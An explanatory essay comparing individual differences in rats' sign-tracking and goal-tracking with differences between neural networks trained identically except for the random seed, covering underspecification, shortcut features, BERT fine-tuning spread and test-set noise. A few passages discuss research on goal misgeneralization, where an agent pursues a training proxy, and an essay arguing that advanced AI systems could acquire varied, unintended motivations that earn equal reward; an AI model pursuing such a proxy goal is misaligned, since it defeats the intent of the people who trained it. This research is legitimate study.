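# Differences between identically trained networks compared with sign-tracking and goal-tracking in rats

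## What is being compared: rats given the same cue and networks given the same training

Sign-tracking and goal-tracking are two ways an animal can respond to a signal for food. A sign-tracker approaches and handles the signal itself, while a goal-tracker goes to where the food will arrive. Rats given the same signal, food and schedule divide between the two responses, with many falling in between. Neural networks can differ in a way that looks similar. Researchers can train one design many times on the same task with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The resulting networks often score alike, but some rely on one feature of the input and some on another.

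Researchers who study rats and those who retrain networks have mostly worked separately, so any similarity between the two kinds of variation is inferred from their separate results. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their initial weights, and compared them using a method that neuroscientists use on brains. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy. In the final layer, though, the distances between pairs of images in one network shared on average only 44% of their variance with the distances in another. This is a good reason to treat a trained network as an individual, but it doesn't show whether networks vary in the way rats do.

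### The lever and the food cup

Researchers observed long ago that animals can learn the same signal and act on it differently. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience to Reward*, recount that Zener saw this in dogs in 1937. He rang a bell before feeding them. Some dogs stepped towards the bell and then backed up to eat, some glanced at it and fixed on the food pan, and others looked back and forth.

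The modern version for rats, Pavlovian conditioned approach, uses a small chamber with a food cup in one wall and a retractable lever beside it. Before training, the rat is given banana-flavoured pellets in its home cage and then in the cup, so it already knows where food arrives when the lever first appears. In each training trial, the lever slides into the chamber with a light behind it and withdraws after 8 seconds. A pellet immediately drops into the cup, whether or not the rat has pressed the lever or put its nose in the cup. Meyer and colleagues ran 25 trials a session, at irregular intervals averaging 90 seconds, with one session a day for five days. Ramos, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same schedule in *Identifying a neurochemical signature of the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*.

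The PavCA index turns a rat's behaviour during those 8 seconds into one number. For each session, Meyer and colleagues average three quantities:

- response bias: (lever presses − cup entries) / (lever presses + cup entries)
- probability difference: the share of trials with a press minus the share with a cup entry
- latency score: (mean time to enter the cup − mean time to press the lever) / 8

Suppose a rat presses the lever 30 times and enters the cup 10 times in a session. It presses on 80% of trials and enters the cup on 20%, and it takes an average of 2 seconds to reach the lever and 6 to reach the cup. Its three values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which average to a session score of about 0.53. The index is the mean of the scores from the fourth and fifth days, and it ranges from −1 for a rat that only goal-tracks to +1 for a rat that only sign-tracks.

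Sign-trackers and goal-trackers both learn that the lever predicts food. Meyer and colleagues report that neither response developed in 51 rats that got the lever and the pellets at unrelated times. The two groups learn at a comparable rate, and each goes to its own target faster and more reliably as the days pass. Over training, goal-trackers enter the food cup more often while the lever is out and less often while it is not. In Ramos and colleagues' experiment, all the rats ate every pellet. Meyer and colleagues interpret the lever as a predictor of food for every rat that, for sign-trackers, also acquires "incentive salience", meaning that it becomes attractive and wanted in its own right.

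It is less certain how much the two groups' knowledge has in common. *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats* describes a rival account, in which goal-trackers have linked the lever to the food, while in sign-trackers the food has only reinforced a habit of approaching the lever. The results from the rats with unrelated levers and pellets don't distinguish between these accounts, because they show only that both responses depend on the pairing of lever and food, which is consistent with either account.

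Neither sign-tracking nor goal-tracking earns the pellet, and a rat that waits at the cup gains at most a second or two, so goal-tracking isn't the correct response, despite its name. Meyer and colleagues argue that sign-tracking is often the better habit outside the laboratory, where a sign of food is usually in the same place as the food. A hungry bird, for example, does well to peck at a worm-hole even when no worm is showing. The habit works badly when an experimenter puts the sign and the food far apart. In an experiment by Hearst and Jenkins, pigeons in a long box walked to the far end to peck a light that signalled food, and kept doing so even when the walk made them miss the food.

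### Seeds, proxies and separating tests

One complete training of one network, called a training run, corresponds to one rat. The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order or choice of training examples. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the seed set both the initial weights and the mazes the network trained in. Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare these to genes and environment. The comparison is useful as long as one remembers that an engineer can hold either the weights or the mazes fixed and vary the other.

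A proxy is a feature or target that coincides with reward (or with the correct label) in training, and that the network relies on instead of what its designer intended. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, "go to the corner" works about as well as "go to the cheese". They call a maze non-distinguishing when every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a maze does not discourage reliance on the proxy. They also prove that a policy that always heads for the corner can still count as near-optimal when some mazes have the cheese elsewhere, if those mazes make up a smaller share of training than the allowed shortfall from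 the best possible score.

Finding out what a network relies on requires a separating test, which presents features separately that appeared together in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained networks to reach a yellow line, then offered each a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. A network that heads for the gem seems to rely on colour, while one that heads for the line seems to rely on shape. However, choosing the line turned out to be unreliable evidence of reliance on shape. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. They traced much of the apparent preference for shape to which of those channels a network had happened to learn to use. A separating test can therefore show that two networks rely on different things before anyone knows what those things are.

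The general condition behind all this is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning fresh examples from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, which they call structural, where the best solution on the training data is the wrong one. For example, some skin-lesion images carry ink marks that doctors made around growths they judged cancerous. Because the doctors may have known things that the image does not show, a network that uses the ink can score better than one that ignores it. One would expect every run to share this defect. An underspecified pipeline, by contrast, can produce both sound and unsound networks with equally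 good held-out scores. D'Amour and colleagues found networks diverging in this way in every application they examined.

### Two features that always agree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a simple example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Suppose every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A network that recognises the animal and a network that recognises the background will both label every photograph correctly, so you couldn't distinguish them by testing them on more photographs like these. But if you showed them a cow on sand, the first network would label it a cow and the second would label it a camel.

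A linear model, much simpler than the networks Lee and colleagues trained, shows how the seed can determine a model's output. Let *a* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, let *b* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let the label *y* be +1 for "cow". The model computes a score, *ua* + *vb*, and outputs "cow" if the score is positive. In training, *a* and *b* both equal *y*, so the score is (*u* + *v*)*y*, and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, depends only on the sum *u* + *v*. Gradient descent, the usual training method, therefore changes *u* and *v* by equal amounts at every step, so their difference stays at its initial value, which the seed sets. For the cow in the desert, *a* is +1 and *b* is −1, so the score is *u* − *v*. The seed therefore determines the output, and training has no effect on it.

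D'Amour and colleagues show the same thing in a standard epidemic model. Early case counts show how fast infections are growing. That growth depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate (one divided by the length of the infectious period), so the counts don't determine either rate separately. Fits that start from different guesses match the early data equally well but can predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

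The linear model is too symmetrical to be typical. Suppose the background is more conspicuous, so that *b* is +2 or −2. There are still two perfect solutions with the same loss, but gradient descent now adds twice as much to *v* as to *u*. If it adds *G* to *u*, the score for the cow in the desert is its initial value minus 3*G*, so every seed yields a background classifier once *G* is large enough. Lee and colleagues say that standard training tends to settle on the most salient features.

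This complicates the contrast between shared and divergent defects. If identically trained networks diverge on a separating test, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the data may have rewarded the failure, as with the ink, or the learning process may have favored that solution even though the data were neutral. D'Amour and colleagues allow for this when they describe retraining as a conservative indicator of underspecification.

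### Reward that is indifferent between outcomes

In both the rats and the networks, more than one outcome appears, and each earns the same reward. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers get the same 25 pellets a session, and the animal classifier and the background classifier have the same loss. Something other than the reward must therefore account for which outcome an individual ends up with. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues similarly that several quite different motivations would all lead an advanced AI system to the highest reward in training. A forecast of which one results must therefore rest on other considerations, such as how simple each is to represent or what earlier training has already instilled.

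Reward produces the learning but does not determine which of the equally rewarded forms it takes. Rats that get the lever and the pellet at unrelated times develop neither sign-tracking nor goal-tracking, and an untrained network recognises neither cows nor grass.

Neither the food reward nor the training loss favours one tendency over another, but the reasons differ. A rat receives its pellet whatever it does, so two visibly different responses can be followed by the same reward. A network's output does affect the loss, which rises with every wrong answer, but the loss does not depend on how the network arrives at a right one. An experimenter can watch a rat's tendency develop from the first day, whereas two networks with opposite tendencies may behave identically until someone runs a test that distinguishes them.

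The first real disanalogy is that the rats' cue remains reliable while experimenters are scoring them. The lever predicts food as well on the fifth day as on the first, so the PavCA index measures a preference between two harmless responses. A network's reliance on a proxy usually becomes apparent when someone breaks the correlation. A separating test therefore measures a preference that now leads the network to give wrong answers or pursue the wrong object.

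Some rat experiments come closer to a separating test. On an omission schedule, touching the lever cancels the pellet, and Meyer and colleagues report that animals keep approaching the lever and sometimes touch it. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that making the food less valuable to the animal affects goal-tracking but not sign-tracking. These results suggest that the two responses would diverge when conditions change, as two networks do. But neither experiment is equivalent to showing a network a cow in the desert, because an omission schedule breaks the link between lever and food only through the animal's own action, and devaluation changes what the food is worth while leaving the link intact.

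### What the evidence has to settle

Whether the likeness goes beyond this shared structure depends on several questions that can be at least partly answered from research in both fields. One is whether individuals fall into a few distinct types or spread along a continuum, since rats have been described both ways. For networks, the difference affects what a forecaster can predict. With distinct types, the forecaster can list the possible outcomes and estimate the probability of each, but with a continuum they can only estimate the average tendency and the spread around it.

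Stability means different things for rats and networks, because a rat goes on living and learning between tests, while a finished network does not change unless someone trains it further. The network will therefore pass any simple retest, and it is more informative to compare its behaviour at different stages of training, or before and after additional training. Generality is a separate matter. A rat that handles a lever signalling food may or may not be drawn to other cues for other rewards, and a network that goes by colour in one maze may or may not do so elsewhere. A tendency that does not carry over to other tasks is of little use for predicting an individual's behaviour beyond the original task.

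The causes of these differences are harder to compare. The rats in these experiments are outbred and differ in genes, supplier and early life before they see a lever, whereas networks that differ only by seed have no such history. A fairer comparison would use animals as nearly identical as breeding and rearing can make them.

In rats, the outcome may be partly predictable before training. Ramos and colleagues measured 22 chemicals in one region of the thalamus before training began. A statistical model using 12 of them accounted for about half of the variation in the later PavCA index in rats held out from the fitting. With only 29 trained rats, that result needs repeating in a new sample. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers rarely try to predict outcomes in networks. They point out that averaging a result over seeds assumes the differences between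 runs are noise, when those differences may be what a theory of training should predict.

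## Studies of rat populations: how stable, general and heritable the difference is

To find out how common each response is, Meyer and colleagues pooled the records of 1,878 male rats that six members of one laboratory had trained between 2004 and 2010. All were Sprague-Dawleys, an outbred stock, meaning that breeders avoid mating close relatives to keep the animals genetically varied.

### Two types or a continuum

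On the first day of training, most of the rats favoured the food cup, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to the pretraining with pellets in the cup. By the fourth and fifth days, the rats' scores had split into two groups, one towards each end of the scale. The correlation between a rat's lever presses and its cup entries during the cue went from −0.18 on day 1 to −0.58 on day 5, so rats that did more of one increasingly did less of the other. Meyer and colleagues called a rat a sign-tracker if its PavCA index was 0.5 or higher and a goal-tracker if it was −0.5 or lower. By this measure, 35% of the rats were sign-trackers, 30% were goal-trackers and 35% were in between.

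They chose 0.5 after looking at single trials in 370 of the rats. Rats beyond 0.5 in either direction made only one of the two responses on more than half of their trials, while rats in between usually made both during the same 8 seconds. Even so, they call the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary", and an invented rat shows why. Suppose it presses the lever 30 times in a session and enters the cup 10 times. It presses on 90% of trials and enters the cup on 40%, and it takes an average of 2 seconds to reach the lever and 5 to reach the cup. Then:

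- response bias: (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5
- probability difference: 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5
- latency score: (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375

The average is 0.46, so if the rat does the same on both scoring days, it counts as an intermediate. But *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus* (Meyer, Cogan and Robinson, 2014) used a cutoff of 0.4, which would make the same rat a sign-tracker. The choice of cutoff matters because about a third of rats have middling scores.

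The way the index is calculated also exaggerates the gap between the groups. A rat that only ever presses the lever gets a response bias of +1 whether it presses ten times a session or a hundred, and if it presses on every trial, its probability difference is also +1. Rats that differ much in vigour can therefore cluster at the ends of the scale. Meyer and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for including latency, which can still vary among rats that respond on every trial.

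Other samples look less like two groups. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola trained 48 Long-Evans rats, a different stock, with sugar water instead of pellets. The scores varied widely and leaned towards goal-tracking (median −0.47), and every rat went to the food site to some degree. In *Genetic characterization of outbred Sprague Dawley rats*, Gileta, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) considered comparing sign-trackers with goal-trackers as if they were patients and healthy controls, but report that dividing a continuous trait in this way was not productive.

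Some rats may score in the middle of the index because of how the equipment works. Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, filmed 40 Long-Evans rats and classified each rat's behaviour second by second in a sample of trials. Most of the rats that the index placed in the middle spent the cue period at the lever, and many of them bit and grabbed it. But they did not often press it with the 25 grams of force needed to register on the switch. Townsend and Smith suggest calling a rat a sign-tracker if it directs at least 75% of its behaviour at the cue. They had chosen conditions likely to produce sign-trackers, so this criterion may reclassify fewer rats in other samples.

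The films also showed variety among the sign-trackers. Rats that sniffed the lever a lot also tended to watch it and touch it lightly, and they bit and grabbed it less, so two rats with the same index can behave quite differently.

On this evidence, rats vary along a continuum and cluster towards both ends, and how strongly they cluster depends on the stock, the food and the scoring method. Scoring can also make networks look more sharply divided than they are. The simple cow-and-camel classifier can only label a cow on sand "cow" or "camel", so a tally of its labels over many seeds would show two types, even though *u* − *v*, the quantity that decides the label, varies continuously.

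### How long the tendency lasts

Meyer and colleagues report that sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates stayed distinct when the laboratory extended training to 22 days. In unpublished data, sign-tracking was also intact after six weeks without training. Over a shorter period, Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues scored 32 rats in successive two-day blocks in *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, and the scores from the last two blocks correlated at about 0.9.

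That last figure compares adjacent days with the same lever and the same food. It shows that the score is a reliable measurement, but not that the rat has a lasting disposition. The six-week gap is a better test of that, but six weeks is a short part of a rat's life, and the task was the same.

Less is known about people. In *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans*, Heck, Durieux and colleagues (2024) found 48 studies that had looked for the two responses. Adults do not readily walk up to a cue and handle it, perhaps because they have learned not to touch what isn't theirs, so most researchers infer attraction from where people look or how fast they react. Heck and colleagues conclude that both behaviours exist in humans, but they found that researchers use very different tasks and apply the term "sign-tracking" inconsistently. They call for validated methods. They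 also quote an earlier review by Colaizzi and colleagues, who said it was unknown whether these tendencies are temporary states, lifelong traits or something that develops with time.

### Suppliers, colonies and genes

Rats sold under the same name can differ considerably. *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior* (Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2013) compared 442 Sprague-Dawley rats from Harlan with 115 from another supplier, Charles River. By the end of training, the average score was on the sign-tracking side of zero for the Harlan rats and on the goal-tracking side for the Charles River rats. Colonies from the same supplier also differed. Two of the Charles River colonies were in the same town in Michigan, and their rats made the same journey by truck, so transport stress is unlikely to explain the difference between those two.

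Differences between rats from different suppliers could come from upbringing as well as genes, however. Colonies have different staff, who may handle young animals differently. Rats that spend time away from their mothers in infancy tend to sign-track more as adults, and rats that grow up in enriched surroundings sign-track less than rats that grow up alone. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also examined the DNA of 66 rats from three Harlan colonies. The colony that differed genetically from the other two also differed in behaviour, but with only three colonies, that could easily be a coincidence.

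The rats that Meyer and colleagues pooled came from both suppliers, so their two groups may partly reflect two populations with opposite tendencies. In *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits*, Hughson, Horvath and colleagues (2019) trained 1,598 "heterogeneous stock" rats, which descend from a cross of eight inbred strains and come from a single breeding colony. About 38% were sign-trackers, 33% intermediates and 29% goal-trackers, close to the split in the pooled sample, so the mixing of suppliers cannot be the main reason for the spread. The split also differed by sex, which the all-male studies could not detect: 43% of the females were sign-trackers and 20% goal-trackers, compared with 33% and 38% of the males.

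Gileta and colleagues used behavioural scores and DNA from 2,281 rats from Harlan and 1,780 from Charles River to estimate how much of the variation in behaviour is associated with genetic differences. They looked at single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are single positions in the DNA where individuals commonly differ. SNP heritability is the share of all the variation in a behaviour that is associated with these differences, estimated from whether pairs of rats that share more variants also behave more alike. For the various measures of sign-tracking and goal-tracking, it was roughly 4–11% among the Harlan rats and 4–21% among the Charles River rats. The measures that researchers use to sort rats into types were among the most heritable.

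These figures leave out several kinds of genetic influence. Gileta and colleagues sequenced only the DNA near certain cutting sites, about 3% of the genome. Laboratory rats inherit DNA in long blocks, so each measured SNP also reflects many unmeasured neighbours, but this method will miss some variants, especially rare ones. The calculation adds up the effects of individual variants, so it leaves out effects that depend on particular combinations. It also compares rats only with others from the same supplier, which excludes the genetic differences between the two populations. On a standard measure, these populations are more than twice as far apart as the major human lineages. If those differences contribute to the behavioural gap between suppliers, heritability in a mixed population would be higher. Gileta and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects of genes and upbringing on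 this gap, and that doing so would require breeding both populations in one facility.

After about 15 generations of selective breeding for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place, nearly all the rats in the high line sign-track and nearly all those in the low line goal-track. This result is compatible with a low heritability, though it seems to suggest a much stronger genetic influence, because small influences that barely show among ordinary rats can accumulate over generations. In the standard model, the change per generation is the heritability multiplied by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. With a heritability of 0.1 and parents one standard deviation above average, the population moves by a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, or 1.5 standard deviations after 15 generations. A line bred in the other direction would end up 3 standard deviations away, so the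 two lines would hardly overlap.

The calculation assumes that the breeders selected for the trait itself, but here they selected for activity. Hughson and colleagues found almost no relation between such activity and the index in ordinary rats, and note that a high and a low line bred separately can come to differ by chance in unrelated traits. The bred lines are therefore good evidence that some genetic variants affect sign-tracking, but a poor guide to how much of the ordinary variation those variants account for. The estimates from Gileta and colleagues are a better guide to that.

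The remaining 80% or more of the variation includes the effects of unmeasured genes, early handling and housing, as well as measurement error. Some of it may also come from chance events in development or in the first few trials that push a rat toward sign-tracking or goal-tracking, which would be the rat's equivalent of a random seed. Population studies like these cannot separate chance from the other sources.

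### What the index predicts about other behaviour

Meyer and colleagues think sign-tracking reflects a broader trait, a propensity to attribute incentive salience to reward cues. If they are right, a rat that approaches the lever should also want it in other circumstances. Researchers usually test this by removing the food cup, moving the lever to the middle of the wall and adding a hole on each side. When the rat pokes its nose into one hole, the lever comes out for a few seconds. The other hole does nothing, and food never arrives. In two earlier experiments that Meyer and colleagues reanalysed, the index correlated at 0.62 and 0.64 with how much a rat worked for the lever in this test, accounting for about 40% of the variance.

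Two studies have repeated the test on a much larger scale, using heterogeneous stock rats from a single colony. Using one colony avoids a problem with mixed samples. If one supplier's rats happened to be higher than another's on two unrelated traits, the traits would be correlated in the mixed sample for reasons that had nothing to do with how either one works. Hughson and colleagues tested their sample at the University of Michigan. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, King, Tripi and colleagues (2021) tested 1,528 rats at the University at Buffalo. They also gave cocaine tests to 1,188 rats at Michigan, a group that overlaps with Hughson and colleagues' sample. The table gives the main results.

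| What the researchers measured | Study | Share of variance that goes with the PavCA index |
|---|---|---|
| Nose pokes that bring out the lever, minus pokes that do nothing | Hughson and colleagues | 7% |
| Lever presses while the lever is out | Hughson and colleagues | 25% |
| Lever presses per presentation earned | King and colleagues | 38% in males, 48% in females |
| Distance travelled in an unfamiliar place | Hughson and colleagues | 1% |
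| Preference for the newer part of a chamber | Hughson and colleagues | less than 0.1% |
| Movement after an injection of cocaine | King and colleagues | no correlation |
| Preference for a floor paired with cocaine | King and colleagues | no correlation |

The high figures show mainly that a habit persists when food no longer follows, because a rat that presses the lever when it comes out is repeating the behavior that gave it a high index. Poking a hole to obtain the lever is a new action, so it better tests whether the rat wants the lever. The index accounts for only 7% of the variance in poking in the large sample, far below the 40% in the smaller experiments. Hughson and colleagues reply that poking understates how much sign-trackers want the lever, because the lever draws them away from the hole. They cite a different procedure without this competition, in which the index accounted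 for 25% of the variance. The index is therefore related to how hard a rat will work for the cue, but predicts it only weakly.

In earlier work with Sprague-Dawley rats, sign-trackers came to prefer a floor they associated with cocaine, while goal-trackers did not. King and colleagues expected the same result, but found that the preference was unrelated to the index. They suggest that the two traits may be linked only in some stocks of rat. This seems possible, but the earlier samples were also much smaller, and small samples produce more spurious correlations.

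Changing the cue can remove the difference. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson classified 47 rats with the lever and then taught them that a tone predicted food. Every rat, including the sign-trackers, went to the food cup during the tone, and sign-trackers and goal-trackers worked equally hard to hear it. Goal-trackers can evidently find a cue rewarding, but less so when the cue is a lever.

In defence of a general trait, Meyer and colleagues argue that it concerns discrete cues that an animal can locate, and that a situation may hide a trait without abolishing it. They also point out that sign-trackers tend to act more impulsively, that dopamine works differently in the two groups, and that sign-tracking predicts responses to some drug cues and even to a cue for something frightening. The argument is reasonable, but a cocaine-paired floor was supposed to reveal the trait, and the argument would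 be stronger if the theory specified beforehand which cues should do so.

### A second lever with a different food

Patitucci and colleagues tested the generality of the difference more directly. They gave each of 32 rats two levers, one on either side of the food well. One lever predicted a food pellet and the other predicted sugar water, and both rewards arrived in the same well. If rats have a general tendency to sign-track or goal-track, a rat that presses one lever should also press the other. The rats were consistent on each lever separately, as the correlations of about 0.9 show. But a rat's score on one lever did not predict its score on the other, with a correlation of 0.01 in one block and −0.05 in the next.

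They explain this by how much each rat likes each food. In their account, a rat that values the food highly goes to where it will arrive, which leaves less time for the lever. A rat that loves pellets and is indifferent to sugar water would goal-track when the lever predicts pellets and sign-track when it predicts sugar water. To test this, they measured liking in another 16 rats. Rats lick in bursts, which are longer when a drink tastes better, regardless of how much the rat drinks in total. Rats with longer bursts for sugar water also goal-tracked more when a lever predicted it, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.69 depending on the length of pause used to mark the end of a burst. Letting the rats drink their fill of sugar water beforehand reduced their visits to the well but not their lever pressing.

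Behaviour on the two levers might also have been independent because of accidents early in training. Each rat might have happened to be doing one thing when food first followed the left lever and another when it first followed the right, and then kept responding to each lever in that way. Iliescu, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning*, used two levers that predicted the same food. Such accidents should still have made behaviour on the two levers independent, but it was closely correlated, at 0.94 for visits to the well and 0.74 for lever presses. These correlations are probably inflated. Half of the 32 rats received pellets and half received sugar water, and pellets produce more of both responses, so some of the correlation must come from combining a more active group with a less active one. The correlations are also between counts of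 each response, whereas Patitucci and colleagues correlated the balance between the two responses.

Neither experiment settles the dispute. With 32 rats, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.35, so this rules out a strong general tendency but not a modest one. Patitucci and colleagues measured liking for sugar water only. Their explanation requires that a rat's liking for each of two foods predicts its behaviour on each of two levers, which they did not show. Their rats were also on restricted food, while Meyer and colleagues' rats could eat freely outside the chamber, and hunger may change how much a food's value matters.

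The two sides agree more than it might seem. In the large samples, the index predicts behaviour best when the rat meets the same lever again, and it predicted nothing about cocaine when King and colleagues changed both the cue and the reward. The simplest explanation is that a rat's tendency is mostly specific to a particular pairing of cue and food, and that any general tendency is modest at most.

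### Two responses in the same rat

Iliescu and colleagues tested whether sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn in different ways, as their labels suggest, by changing the rules after training. In their first experiment, one lever predicted food and the other predicted nothing. After 12 days they swapped the two. In sign-trackers and goal-trackers alike, visits to the food well adjusted within the first two days, while lever pressing hardly changed. A rat's lever presses just before the swap correlated at 0.83 with its presses just after, but its visits to the well showed no significant correlation. The same thing happened in the second experiment, when they replaced pellets with sugar water or the reverse.

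Iliescu and colleagues conclude that the flexibility is "in the behavior" and not "in the rat". On their account, every rat learns both the link between lever and food and the habit of approaching the lever, and rats differ in the weight they give to each. Simulations of the two types make a similar assumption. In the cow-and-camel classifier, too, every copy has both weights and the seed affects only their balance. The account also implies that a rat's type is less fixed than the retests suggest. A goal-tracker's score is steady as long as the lever's relation to food stays the same, but half of what goes into that score can change in two days.

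Experiments that reduce the value of the food have produced similar results, with some complications. Morrison and colleagues let trained rats drink sugar water in their home cages, then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Control rats had the same drink and injection, but on different days. The researchers then presented the lever without sugar water, so any change in behavior had to come from what the rats remembered. Only goal-tracking fell, almost entirely in rats that mainly goal-tracked. However, the researchers had divided the rats at the median score of −0.47, so their "sign-trackers" included many that others would call intermediates.

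More recent experiments qualify the finding. Townsend and Smith review several from 2018 onwards in which sign-tracking declined after the food had made the rats ill, but only if this happened in the training chamber. Sign-tracking is therefore sensitive to the value of the food, but it may depend less than goal-tracking does on what the rat learned in another place.

Townsend and Smith also used their cameras to compare two ways of taking the food away. For 20 rats, pressing the lever now cancelled the pellet, and for another 20 the pellets stopped altogether. Over five sessions, lever pressing fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the automatic counts alone would not have shown that most rats in the first group were still engaging with the lever. On film, these rats, which could still earn pellets by not pressing, stayed with the lever for at least 80% of the moments scored, but they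 sniffed it instead of biting it as before. The rats whose pellets had stopped lost almost all interest in the lever. Some of them still counted as sign-trackers on the index, because a rat that touches the lever once or twice in a session and never visits the cup can get a high score.

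## Supervised networks retrained with different seeds

Population studies of rats cannot isolate the effect of chance, but researchers can train a network many times, changing only the random seed. Much of this work has used supervised networks, which learn from examples labeled with the right answer.

### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers usually "fine-tune" it, or train it a little more on their own task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of it to decide whether one sentence implies another. Every copy started with the same BERT weights. The seed set only the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

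The copies behaved nearly alike on new examples from the same source. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. In the training data, a sentence often implies another that reuses its words, so a network can do well by checking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs where this shortcut fails because the subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

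Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copies did only modestly better than chance, and none had reliably learned to tell subjects from objects. Five of the test's six main categories gave fairly consistent results across copies. The large spread came from the sixth, sentences that reuse the same words in a different arrangement. The seed mainly changed how much a copy relied on one shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that networks have too few built-in biases to favour one.

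D'Amour and colleagues found similar spreads in several other fields. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on images from familiar ones.

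They also pretrained a larger BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. To test for stereotypes, they checked whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to a sentence about a man or to one about a woman, and did the same for other jobs. They then correlated these ratings with the actual share of women in each job. The correlation was about 0.3 in some copies and 0.7 in others, although all 100 did about equally well on the similarity task.

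A seed that produces one shortcut does not necessarily produce others. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 copies on McCoy and colleagues' task and gave them stress tests, including misspelt words, irrelevant negations and the sentences that defeat the word-sharing shortcut. The copies usually ranked similarly on two versions of the same test, but their scores on most pairs of different tests were only weakly correlated. Similarly, for the rats with two levers, the score on one lever did not predict the score on the other.

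Most studies of BERT had used one publicly released version, so their findings might have been peculiar to that version. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. They also provided the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty of results from a limited number of pretraining seeds.

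### Telling a real difference from sampling error

If one run scores 84.8% and another 83.6%, the first may be a better network, or it may have been lucky with the test questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this by training a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After the longest training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on a test of 10,000 images. Jordan split the images into two halves and checked whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so their lead was almost entirely luck. After short training, runs that did well on one half did tend to do well on the other, so the partly trained runs differed in quality.

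A second method is to calculate how much variation luck alone would produce. Let *n* be the number of test images and *εᵢ* the share of runs that get image *i* wrong. If a run's errors are independent of one another, like flips of differently weighted coins, then the variance of the test error across runs is

(1/*n*²) × the sum of *εᵢ*(1 − *εᵢ*) over all the images.

Subtracting this from the observed variance and multiplying the remainder by *n*/(*n* − 1) gives an estimate of the real variation. For the fully trained classifiers, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The estimated standard deviation of the real differences in accuracy was only about 0.033 points.

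The same reasoning gives different answers for the two tests that McCoy and colleagues ran on their copies. The ordinary test had 9,815 examples, and two copies disagreed on 6.9% of them. With independent errors, the standard deviation would be at most 0.19 points, so the scores of 100 copies would typically span nearly a full point. They spanned 1.2 points, and luck could account for most of that. For the swapped sentences, the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is at most 0.25, so luck can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of sentences. Even with only 100 sentences, that would be 5 points, and the copies' scores would typically span about 25 points. They spanned 66, so the differences on this test must be largely real.

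Jordan found the same contrast in image classifiers. Across 1,000 runs on ImageNet, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan describes the reason as unknown, but underspecification would explain it, since training constrains what a network does with sketches less than what it does with photographs. One exception was a larger variation on an ordinary test, where fine-tuning the larger version of BERT to recognise paraphrases gave a real standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

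Small subgroups need particular care because their scores are noisier. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, and accuracy on some skin types varied a lot between copies. To see whether small samples could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels many times and measured the variation in each shuffled group. For one skin type, only 3% of shuffles produced as much variation as the real labels. For another, 29% did, so the variation on that skin type could easily be noise.

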